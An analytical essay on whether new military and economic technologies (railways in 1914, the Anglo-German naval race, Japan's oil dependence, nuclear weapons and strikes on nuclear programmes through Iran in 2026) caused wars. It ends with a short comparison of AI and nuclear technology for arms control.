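Railways had changed how fast such a quarrel could turn into a general war. They were a civilian technology first, but Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, traces their military use to Prussia in the 1840s. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, credits better railways with helping the German states outnumber the French two to one in the opening battles of 1870. By 1914 the continental armies relied on calling up reservists, civilians with past military training, and sending them to the frontier by train. An army could multiply its strength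 in two weeks this way, but only if the trains followed a plan that staff officers had drawn up in advance and could hardly change once it was under way.

Germany depended on speed more than any other power. It expected to fight France and Russia together, so it planned to beat France while Russia was still assembling its army. Every day that Russia gained made this harder. The plan also required German troops to seize Liège, a Belgian fortress that controlled a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare to defend it. Germany therefore had to attack almost as soon as it mobilised.

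Taylor (1969) drew the boldest conclusion, arguing in *War by Timetable* that railway timetables "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen. One exchange seems to support him. When the Kaiser asked whether the army could march only against Russia, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, gives more weight to what leaders believed. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender, yet generals across Europe had convinced themselves that attackers would win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better guns favour the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, he reasoned, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the margin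 grows to 10,000. Foch overlooked that the ratio stays at two to one, and that men in a trench are much harder to hit than men running towards it.

If attackers have the advantage, even a short delay in mobilising can look fatal. In 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russian leaders feared that Germany could mobilise in secret and hoped to do so themselves. They were astonished when the German ambassador arrived at their foreign ministry with one of the red posters announcing Russia's mobilisation. Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by moving first, because its rivals noticed most secret measures within hours. He concludes that the war was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure".

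Van Evera also weakens Taylor's case. Russia's lack of a plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone is a standard example of a timetable that left no choice. But Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew that Russia was mobilising fully, so a more flexible Russian plan might have changed nothing. Van Evera suspects the plans were rigid partly because officers had prepared only the options they thought wise.

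Political leaders in 1914 had already accepted a serious risk of war when the mobilisation timetables put pressure on them. In the exchange *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg points out that the Russian government decided on far-reaching preparations on 24 and 25 July, several days before the general mobilisation. It tried to hide them, which suggests that it knew how Germany might respond. Trachtenberg also finds it astonishing how little thought governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement. The timetables did add pressure, and Moltke complained on 28 July that Germany's position was getting worse by the day.

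Lieber (2007) raises a more radical objection in *The New History of World War I*, arguing from newer evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they did not misjudge modern warfare or attack for fear that their enemies would move first. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* likewise reports that Moltke came to expect a long war, and that German officers disagreed about whether a short one was possible. Van Evera, however, quotes a diplomat's report that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. The two views are partly compatible, since the staff could have hoped to beat France quickly and still expected a long war with Russia and Britain. But if Lieber is right about the men who made the decision, faith in a quick victory explains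 much less than Van Evera thought.

#### The track that Russia had not yet laid

Railways could still have contributed by giving Germany a motive for preventive war. In 1913 France and Russia agreed on new railways in Russian Poland that would bring Russian divisions to the front up to 30% faster by 1917 or 1918. On 7 July 1914 Russia's legislature gave final approval to the "Great Programme", which was to enlarge the peacetime army by 40% over four years. The same day, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said Germany's position would be untenable once the Polish railways were complete. According to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke had already proposed in May that Germany provoke a war soon, because its enemies would be too strong in two or three years.

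Germany's position closely resembles that of the declining state in the model of shifting power. Germany could not easily outbuild its rivals. Stevenson notes that spending on battleships and then on soldiers had pushed its finances into deficit, and that it had paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax. The French army was temporarily weaker because it had just taken in many new conscripts.

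Some historians doubt that the danger was real. In the same exchange, Stephen Schuker argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. Jervis replies that their fears do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations. These fears could motivate German leaders whether or not they were justified. Dale Copeland, another contributor, goes further and argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia.

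New technology was only a small part of what Germany feared. Equipment probably made up less than a quarter of continental army budgets, and Stevenson describes the land arms race of 1910 to 1914 as mainly a competition for trained men. Railways were an old technology by then, and Russia was about to have many more of them. But Russia's extra men would have threatened Germany less if they had taken months to arrive.

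The war had many other causes. France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back, Austria-Hungary feared Serbian nationalism, and Russia had ambitions in the Balkans. The powers also had railways and mobilisation plans during the crises of 1905-06, 1908-09, 1911 and 1912-13, and got through them without going to war with one another. Gavin concludes that railways did not cause the war, although the hope that they and other new capabilities would make it short and decisive may have encouraged governments to gamble. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* raises a similar possibility, that alliances caused the war and railways were a catalyst.

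A catalyst still counts as a contribution by the counterfactual standard. Some war in the Balkans was likely in 1914 with or without fast trains, but the trains probably made a general war that summer more likely, mainly because German leaders expected to lose if war came after a certain date. The evidence that timetables left them no choice is much weaker.

### Dreadnoughts and the Anglo-German race

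The Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship carried ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than other battleships. It made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large stock, so a rival that matched Britain in the new type could hope to erase a lead built up over decades. Stevenson warns against treating such a ship as an outside force acting on states, since a state chose to build it. Britain was already in a naval race with Germany when it made that choice.

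The table shows the number of dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in each country's yearly building programme. It leaves out *Dreadnought* itself, three battlecruisers of the same 1905 programme, and three later ships that British dominions and colonies paid for.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
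| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **23** |

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it and would have to treat Germany with more respect. He did not need to equal the Royal Navy to do this. In 1908 Germany ordered twice as many ships as Britain, which caused a panic in London. The Admiralty also suspected Germany of building faster than it admitted. The British government ordered eight ships in the following year's programme.

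Germany could not keep up, and Britain had won the naval race more than two years before the war. In the winter of 1911-12 Germany moved its spending priority from battleships to the army, partly because the fleet had been a disappointing means of pressure in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. In early 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he would accept a ratio of ten German battleships to sixteen British ones.

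The race nevertheless had lasting effects on who would fight whom. Britain had settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, for reasons that went well beyond the German navy. But to face that navy, Britain brought battleships home from the Mediterranean in 1912, while France concentrated its fleet there. France's northern coast then depended on British goodwill, and on 2 August 1914 the British government promised to protect it against the German fleet. Stevenson calls the naval race a major reason the British government and public accepted war with Germany.

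The fleet may also have misled the Germans. Early in 1914 Jagow predicted that Britain would hesitate to protect France, and remarked, "We have not built our fleet in vain". Van Evera thinks that German leaders wanted a war against France and Russia but not Britain, and that they tried to calm the crisis after 29 July because they had realised Britain would not stay neutral. If so, the fleet, which was meant to keep Britain out of a war, first made Britain more hostile and then made Germany too confident that Britain would stay neutral.

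Britain had reasons to fight Germany besides the naval race. It had long opposed any one power dominating the continent, and it objected to a German army in Belgium. The two countries could easily have gone to war without the race, though British opinion would probably have been more divided. The race also had little to do with the quarrel over Serbia that started the war, and contributed more to Britain's entry into it.

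Germany put its navy ahead of its army from 1897, and by the time it reversed that priority, its military advantage over France and Russia was shrinking fast. Its spending to challenge Britain at sea thus contributed indirectly to the weakness on land that alarmed Moltke in 1914.

### Ironclads, and other races without a war

Sixty years earlier Britain had been through a similar contest with France. With steam, a fleet no longer had to wait for the wind, and in 1845 Lord Palmerston told the House of Commons that it had turned the Channel into a river that an army could cross by a "steam bridge". France launched a fast steam battleship, *Napoléon*, in 1850, and the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in 1859. Spencer-Churchill (2021) notes in *Embrace the Arms Race in Asia* that the French were briefly ahead of the British in building such ships. Britain answered in 1860 with *Warrior*,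 which was larger and faster and had an all-iron hull.

Many people in Britain believed an invasion was possible. The country went through repeated scares, volunteers formed rifle corps, and the government built a costly ring of forts around its southern dockyards. The politician Richard Cobden ridiculed the alarms in his pamphlet *The Three Panics* (1862). Britain and France also had real disputes. An attempt to kill Napoleon III in 1858, plotted by exiles in England, infuriated the French, and France's annexation of Nice and Savoy in 1860 alarmed the British.

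Britain and France raced to build ironclad warships but did not fight each other. They had fought Russia together in the Crimea between 1854 and 1856, and they signed a treaty lowering tariffs in January 1860, when the race was at its height. Neither claimed territory that the other regarded as vital. The race slowed in the 1860s, and after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, France had a more urgent rival on land.

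This race looks technically much like the one with Germany. A new type of ship threatened an established lead, the leading navy panicked, and its country's larger industry restored the lead. Anyone who studied only the race with Germany could conclude that such contests end in war. Social scientists call this selection bias. Choosing cases by their outcome makes whatever came before the outcome look like its cause.

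The table lists seven arms races between great powers that Stevenson mentions, and they give a fairer picture than the famous ones alone. It leaves out a race in the Balkans between Austria-Hungary and its smaller neighbours Serbia and Montenegro, which began in 1906 and also ended in the war of 1914.

| Race | Rivals | War between them? |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, 1840s to 1860s | Britain and France | No |
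| Land, 1866-70 | France and Prussia | Yes, 1870 |
| Naval, 1884-1904 | Britain against France and Russia | No |
| Land, 1887-93 | Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia | No |
| Naval, 1898-1914 | Britain and Germany | Yes, 1914 |
| Land and naval, 1904-11 | Austria-Hungary and Italy | Yes, 1915 |
| Land, 1910-14 | Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia | Yes, 1914 |

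Four of the seven pairs of rivals ended up at war, but three of those four fought in the same war. Italy and Austria-Hungary were formally allies while they raced and fought only after others had started a general war, so it is unclear whether their race should count as one that led to war. Seven races and two separate wars are far too few to show reliably how often such races end in war.

The land arms race of 1887 to 1893 is the most useful comparison with 1914, because the powers, the emerging alliances and many of the fears were similar. Russia raised its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men to 610,000 between 1883 and 1893. Germany increased its peacetime army from 427,000 to 557,000 over roughly the same period. The elder Helmuth von Moltke wanted a preventive war against Russia in 1887, but Chancellor Otto von Bismarck overruled him. France's new fortresses seemed to rule out a quick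 invasion, and the German General Staff increasingly doubted that it could defeat Russia quickly. By 1890 the elder Moltke was saying in public that short wars between major powers might no longer be possible.

German generals therefore had a preventive motive in both periods, but the government acted on it only in 1914. Doubt that a war would be short seems to have helped restrain Germany in the 1880s. This is hard to reconcile with Lieber's account, in which German leaders had similar doubts in 1914 and went to war anyway. The difference may be due to Bismarck, or to the series of crises after 1905, which had got governments used to the idea of war. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

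### Oil and Japan in 1941

By the Second World War, warships and aircraft ran on oil, and Japan had almost none of its own. It had coal at home and in Manchuria, the Chinese region it had seized in 1931, but it bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Oil-burning engines had made Japan's navy faster and its air force possible, but they also made both dependent on a country that opposed Japanese expansion.

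Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since July 1937. The United States responded slowly, restricting aviation fuel and some scrap metal in July 1940 and all scrap iron and steel that September. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 26 July, and further restrictions on oil followed on 1 August. Historians disagree about whether he intended a complete embargo, but officials released none of the frozen funds for oil purchases, and the trade stopped. Britain and the Dutch took similar steps.

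Japan's leaders now had a deadline. On 31 July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that the country had oil for two years, or for a year and a half if it went to war. He thought it better to fight soon, though he wasn't sure Japan could win. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and other concessions. The United States replied by asking Japan to withdraw from all of China and Indochina, and on 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

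Copeland builds a general theory on cases of this kind in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014). Liberals have long argued that trade prevents war because fighting would destroy the trade, while realists answer that dependence on trade makes a state feel vulnerable and tempts it to seize what it needs. Copeland argues that either can be true, depending on what the state expects. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but if it expects to lose that trade, it has a reason to fight before it weakens.

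Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that trade is worth 10 a year to a state, that losing it would cost 20, and that war is worth −5. If q is the probability that trade continues, peace is worth

10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20.

When the state is 90% sure that its trade will continue, peace is worth 7, which is better than war. At 40%, peace is worth −8, which is worse than war. The two are equal at 50%. The state depends on trade to the same degree in each case, and only its expectations differ.

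The theory describes Japan's deadline well, but it leaves out why the trade stopped. The embargo was a response to a war of conquest that Japan had been waging for four years and was about to extend. Japan was also preparing for a wider war before it lost its oil. Spencer-Churchill notes that Japan recalled its merchant ships from the Atlantic on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze. On the same day, its leaders approved the move south, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan is therefore a poor example of a state driven to war by economic fear, because it caused its own loss of trade.

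Copeland answers that fear about trade helped cause the conquests in the first place. The United States raised its tariffs sharply in 1930, and Britain and its dominions agreed to favour one another's goods in 1932, so a country with few raw materials had reason to doubt that it could rely on foreign markets. That fear may explain why expansion appealed to so many people in Japan. It explains less well why army officers staged the incident that began the seizure of Manchuria in 1931, or why Japan kept fighting in China even though the war made it more dependent on American oil.

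The crisis also involved a commitment problem. Oil would have eased Japan's fears but also fuelled further conquest, and Japan could not convince the United States that it wouldn't use the oil that way. By late November neither side had much faith in a deal. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Roosevelt was asking how to get Japan to fire the first shot without putting the United States in too much danger.

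Japan was already at war in China, and the United States opposed it. Japan's dependence on oil probably made a war between the two countries in 1941 considerably more likely. If its navy had burned Japanese coal, Japan would not have had only eighteen months to win or give up. It might still have attacked Britain and the Netherlands for rubber and tin, and the United States might have joined in later. The embargo explains the date of Japan's attack on the United States better than it explains the hostility between them. But a delay could have mattered a great deal, because by December 1941 German forces had stalled outside Moscow, and Japanese leaders who had counted on a German victory might have reconsidered.

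### Did armaments make war inevitable?

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote in his memoirs, *Twenty-Five Years* (1925), that the growth of armaments in Europe, and the insecurity and fear they caused, had made war inevitable. He knew the crisis firsthand, but he also had a reason to prefer an explanation that spread the blame and played down the choices of ministers like himself.

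The 1930s seemed to refute Grey, since many people concluded that Britain and France had armed too little and too late. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* argues that this lesson is as crude as Grey's. Hitler had planned to gain military supremacy while his rivals did not rearm, but they began to do so in 1935 and 1936. By 1939 he accepted that he was losing the race and that his position would worsen, so he risked a general war by attacking Poland. As in 1914, the prospect of falling behind encouraged a government to fight early. But Hitler had intended wars of conquest from the beginning, so the race affected the timing of the war more than whether it happened.

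Spencer-Churchill rejects Grey's view completely. He argues that political disagreement causes both the arms race and the war, and that every war after an arms build-up happened because the country attacked was weak. This does not fit 1914 well, because Germany was alarmed by Russia's growing strength. He also concedes that races make leaders anxious about missing an opportunity that may never return, but denies that they cause war. By the counterfactual standard, a race that has this effect on leaders can be one of the causes, even if a political quarrel started the race.

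Stevenson's judgement is the most convincing. He calls the arms race on land and the shift in the military balance necessary for the war of 1914, but by no means sufficient to explain it. "Necessary" may be too strong, since nobody can rule out that war would have started some other way. Stevenson thinks arms races are most dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other, as seemed to be happening in 1870 and 1914. Even then leaders have alternatives to war. In the spring of 1914 the Germans were still considering building more railways and fortresses and calling up more men.

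### From four cases to a general claim

Case studies are good evidence of motive and mechanism. Bethmann's remark about the Polish railways and Nagano's estimate of the oil supply show that leaders reasoned about closing windows of opportunity, as the models assume. A large statistical dataset could not show this, because it would record that a war followed an arms race but not what anyone in the cabinet said about it.

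Such evidence has weaknesses even for a single war. Generals who want more money exaggerate threats, and statesmen who want to escape blame stress how little choice they had. Scholars still disagree about 1914 after more than a century of work, and Jervis and colleagues disagree about it among themselves.

Lieber points out that scholars drew the security dilemma and the offence-defence balance largely from the First World War, and then often used the same war to test theories built on them. A theory will naturally fit the case that inspired it, so the war is a weak test of these theories. The oil embargo is a somewhat more independent test of the preventive motive, and the naval race with France is a useful warning, but neither shows how often a new technology leads to war. Finding that out would require counting all the comparable rivalries, including the many that ended quietly and that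 few historians have written about.

Gavin compares railways with cyber capabilities, which are also dual-use and also leave less time for decisions. The analogy is imperfect because a railway is visible, and its direction and capacity are hard to change quickly. German officers could study Russia's building plans and work out roughly when the new lines would become dangerous. Cyber capabilities depend mostly on software and skilled people, and outsiders can hardly measure them before someone uses them. A government that feared a rival's progress would find it much harder to tell when it would be too late to fight. That might weaken the motive for preventive war, but it would also make it easier for both sides to believe they were ahead.

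## Nuclear weapons: a race without a great-power war, and attacks on nuclear programmes

The American and Soviet nuclear race had much in common with the arms races that ended in war. The United States had a large lead in a decisive weapon, the lead was shrinking, and its generals could see that a later war would go worse for them than an early one. Yet the two countries never fought each other, except in secret air combat between Soviet and American pilots over Korea. Governments have instead used force against the nuclear programmes of weaker states, most recently in Iran.

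### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. It had no nuclear-armed rival until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. By the mid-1950s both had hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful. The table gives later estimates of how many warheads each country had.

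| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |

The risk of war depended more on where the warheads were than on how many there were. In the 1950s most were to be carried by bombers at a limited number of airfields, so a surprise attack might have destroyed much of the enemy's force on the ground. Both sides spent heavily to remove this danger. The first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and from 1962 the United States put missiles in underground silos. The Soviet Union followed later in the decade. By about 1970 each country had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack.

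In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie called guaranteed retaliation "the first and most vital step" in American security in the atomic age, in a passage quoted by the defence think tank CSBA.

Many scholars credit the secure second strike with preventing a third world war, and Roland calls nuclear weapons the first in history "that the holders dared not use". Bargaining models suggest why. A secure second strike makes war too destructive for even a declining state to gain from, and it removes the reward for striking first. It also leaves less room for false optimism. German leaders in 1914 could imagine defeating France within weeks, but leaders in 1970 could foresee that a nuclear war would devastate Moscow and Washington.

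If this is right, the effect of nuclear weapons on the risk of war depended on how they were deployed. Keeping warheads on bombers parked in the open made a surprise attack more attractive, and putting them in submarines discouraged one.

### Luck and other explanations

Deterrence may explain less of the long peace than its supporters think. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one account from the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down, though others aboard remembered it differently. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer,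 Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve only five. Researchers have since run experiments on automated launch to test whether people in his position would still overrule a machine.

Believers in deterrence answer that all these episodes ended peacefully and that fear of nuclear war made leaders careful. This is a reasonable argument about Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both looked for a way out in 1962, but it is less convincing about computer faults, which fear does not prevent. The Cuban crisis was also about nuclear missiles, so the weapons helped to create the danger as well as making leaders careful.

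The absence of nuclear war since 1949 makes it unlikely that the risk was as high as 5% a year, but it cannot show whether the risk was 1% or almost zero. At a risk of 5% a year, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 2%. At 3% a year it would be about 10%, and at 1% about 46%.

Europe's great powers also did not fight one another from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914, when they had no nuclear weapons. The peace since the Second World War has lasted longer than either of those periods. If Communist China already counted as a great power in 1950, however, that peace began only in 1953, because American and Chinese armies fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. China had no nuclear weapons then, so the Korean War doesn't contradict the claim about secure second strikes, but a huge American lead in nuclear weapons did not keep China out of a large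 war.

Other factors may also have kept the peace, such as memories of the Second World War and the fact that both superpowers had done well out of that war. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes the political scientist John Mueller's view that the effects of nuclear proliferation are perhaps "imperceptible". The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* criticises deterrence theory for taking almost no account of history, even though prominent scholars believe they know why no thermonuclear war has happened. Mueller probably goes too far. The logic of the second strike is simple and leaders on both sides plainly understood it, although nobody can say how much of the peace it explains.

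### Safety at the top, fighting below

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that when nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely, they make smaller wars more likely. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, finds the idea in a 1954 remark about the hydrogen bomb by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it in the 1960s. Once two rivals know that neither can disarm the other, each may think it can seize a border post or arm a rebel movement without provoking a nuclear response.

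Scholars read the paradox in two ways. On the "red-line" reading, both sides know where the limit is, and small clashes carry almost no risk of a nuclear exchange. On the "brinkmanship" reading, a state starts a clash partly because it might get out of hand, hoping that the other side will give way first, so small clashes can lead to a large war. Johnson prefers the brinkmanship reading and illustrates it with fictional stories about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Such stories can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely it is to do so.

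The paradox fits a good deal of history. The superpowers backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Pakistan sent troops across the line of control at Kargil in 1999, a year after it and India both tested nuclear weapons. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries armed Ukraine but kept their own armies out. These cases don't prove that nuclear weapons caused the smaller wars. Johnson points out that research on the paradox relies heavily on two rivalries, one between the superpowers and the other between India and Pakistan, and that the causation may run the other way, because states that are already fighting have more reason to want a bomb.

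### Preventive wars that leaders rejected

In the model of shifting power, a declining state attacks before its rival catches up. The United States was in this position from 1945, and some Americans considered attacking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic plants before they became a threat. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, after a newspaper reported that he was ready to destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at a moment of its choosing. The following year a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing about a war.

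At first, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate, the United States had too few bombs to count on winning a war. It had only about 50 in mid-1948. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. By 1955 the United States had some 2,400 warheads, but by then Soviet bombers could have devastated its allies and perhaps hit some American cities.

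American leaders had reasons besides cost to reject preventive war. NSC-68, a strategy paper that President Truman received in April 1950, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, for whom Pearl Harbor was a recent memory. Eisenhower asked what anyone would do after victory with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He publicly dismissed preventive war in August 1954, and his government rejected it in formal policy a few months later. It is hard to say which reason mattered most, because they all favoured the same decision.

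China's programme prompted a similar debate. Fuhrmann reports that President Kennedy was deeply concerned about a Chinese bomb, and that his officials considered tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese nuclear plants and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint pressure on China, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that bombing would only delay the programme, since the United States might not know of every site. That September President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

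Five years later the Soviet Union faced the same question, after Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on the Ussuri river in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The American government made clear that it would object. China by then had a few dozen warheads and could have hit targets in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet army had little wish to fight a long war against the world's most populous country. The two governments reopened talks that autumn. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant to strike or wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

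### The attacks that happened

Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged it the year before, early in the Iran-Iraq War. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them on Israel. France had sold Iraq the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting it. Fuhrmann argues that rivals with a history of war assume the worst about each other, so inspections did not reassure Israel.

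In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al Kibar. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but declined because he expected that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". But few governments condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed what was left.

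In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann count 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, starting with a failed British commando raid on a heavy-water plant in Norway. Almost all happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. The peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly, and the wartime strikes delayed it less.

Fuhrmann describes about ten other pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear programme but held back. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to strike a South African plant, but the United States responded coolly. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk war over North Korea's reactors until the two governments made a deal.

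*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analyses attacks and serious plans for attack on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 to find out what separates these cases from ordinary rivalries. States were more likely to target a programme if they had fought its owner before and if its owner was a dictatorship. The threat of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them, a finding Fuhrmann and Kreps stress in their 2009 working paper.

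This last result applies only to conventional retaliation, because the dataset covers only targets without nuclear weapons. It cannot show that leaders would ignore a nuclear threat, so it need not conflict with the debates of the 1950s and 1960s, in which the fear of retaliation clearly mattered. Fuhrmann himself says the United States left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

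### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran, and because its plants were too dispersed, and some perhaps too secret, for bombing to work well. That history had changed by 2025, since Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other twice in 2024, but the plants were still just as hard to destroy.

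Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, shortly before a sixth round of talks between Iran and the United States. It bombed nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, notes that Israel had no weapon able to reach the most deeply buried facilities, and suggests that Israel hoped to draw the United States in. On 21 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plant at Fordow with the largest conventional bomb in their arsenal, and cruise missiles hit two other sites. All three were declared sites under IAEA safeguards, and the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. But Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's programme ranged from a few months,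 in an early American intelligence report, to "many years", according to Israel.

A much larger war followed on 28 February 2026, again during talks. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, reports that American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that Iran hit back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. He also spoke of missiles and of an opportunity for Iranians to overthrow their government. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June as a basis for ending the war, but were still exchanging strikes in August, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that at the start of December the US Navy was blockading Iran and had turned back 163 ships, while Iran claimed that tankers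 were hitting its mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

The effect on the programme is disputed. A Washington research group concluded in May that the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to build a weapon (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, 2026). But inspectors have not visited the bombed sites since June 2025, and the highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan it has never been able to inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief rules out inspections as long as the agency refuses to condemn the attacks, according to the Iranian outlet Press TV (*Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026).

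Iran's nuclear programme probably made both wars more likely, though its missiles and armed allies gave Israel and the United States other reasons to fight. Before June 2025 outsiders knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was, but the attacks left them less certain. A government that fears Iran may be building a bomb now has less to reassure it, and so more reason to strike again.

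### Who gets attacked

Every deliberate campaign to stop a nuclear programme by force has targeted a state that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The nearest exception is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles towards Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles landed nowhere near the site, and Iraq was already under American bombardment when it fired them.

Deterrence is only part of the explanation. Such an attack is meant to prevent a bomb, so there is less to gain once the bomb exists. The attackers were also far stronger in the air than their targets, and two of the targets, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, depended on a single reactor. But some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union after its first nuclear test in 1949, and Soviet officials at least discussed striking China after its first test in 1964. Both governments held back even though the motive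 remained.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs helped to show in 1961 that the Soviet Union had perhaps 10 to 25 long-range launchers. AI capabilities are harder to count. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs visible plants, but AI's military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips are computing. As with cyber capabilities, rivals are therefore more likely to misjudge who is ahead, though an attacker would also find it harder to know what to hit.

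Governments built the first nuclear bombs in secret, whereas private firms build the leading AI systems, sell access to them and advertise what they can do. Foreign governments can learn something about a rival's progress from this publicity, but a firm has commercial reasons to exaggerate, and its own government may not know what the firm is holding back. A government that wanted to promise restraint would have to do so on behalf of competing companies.

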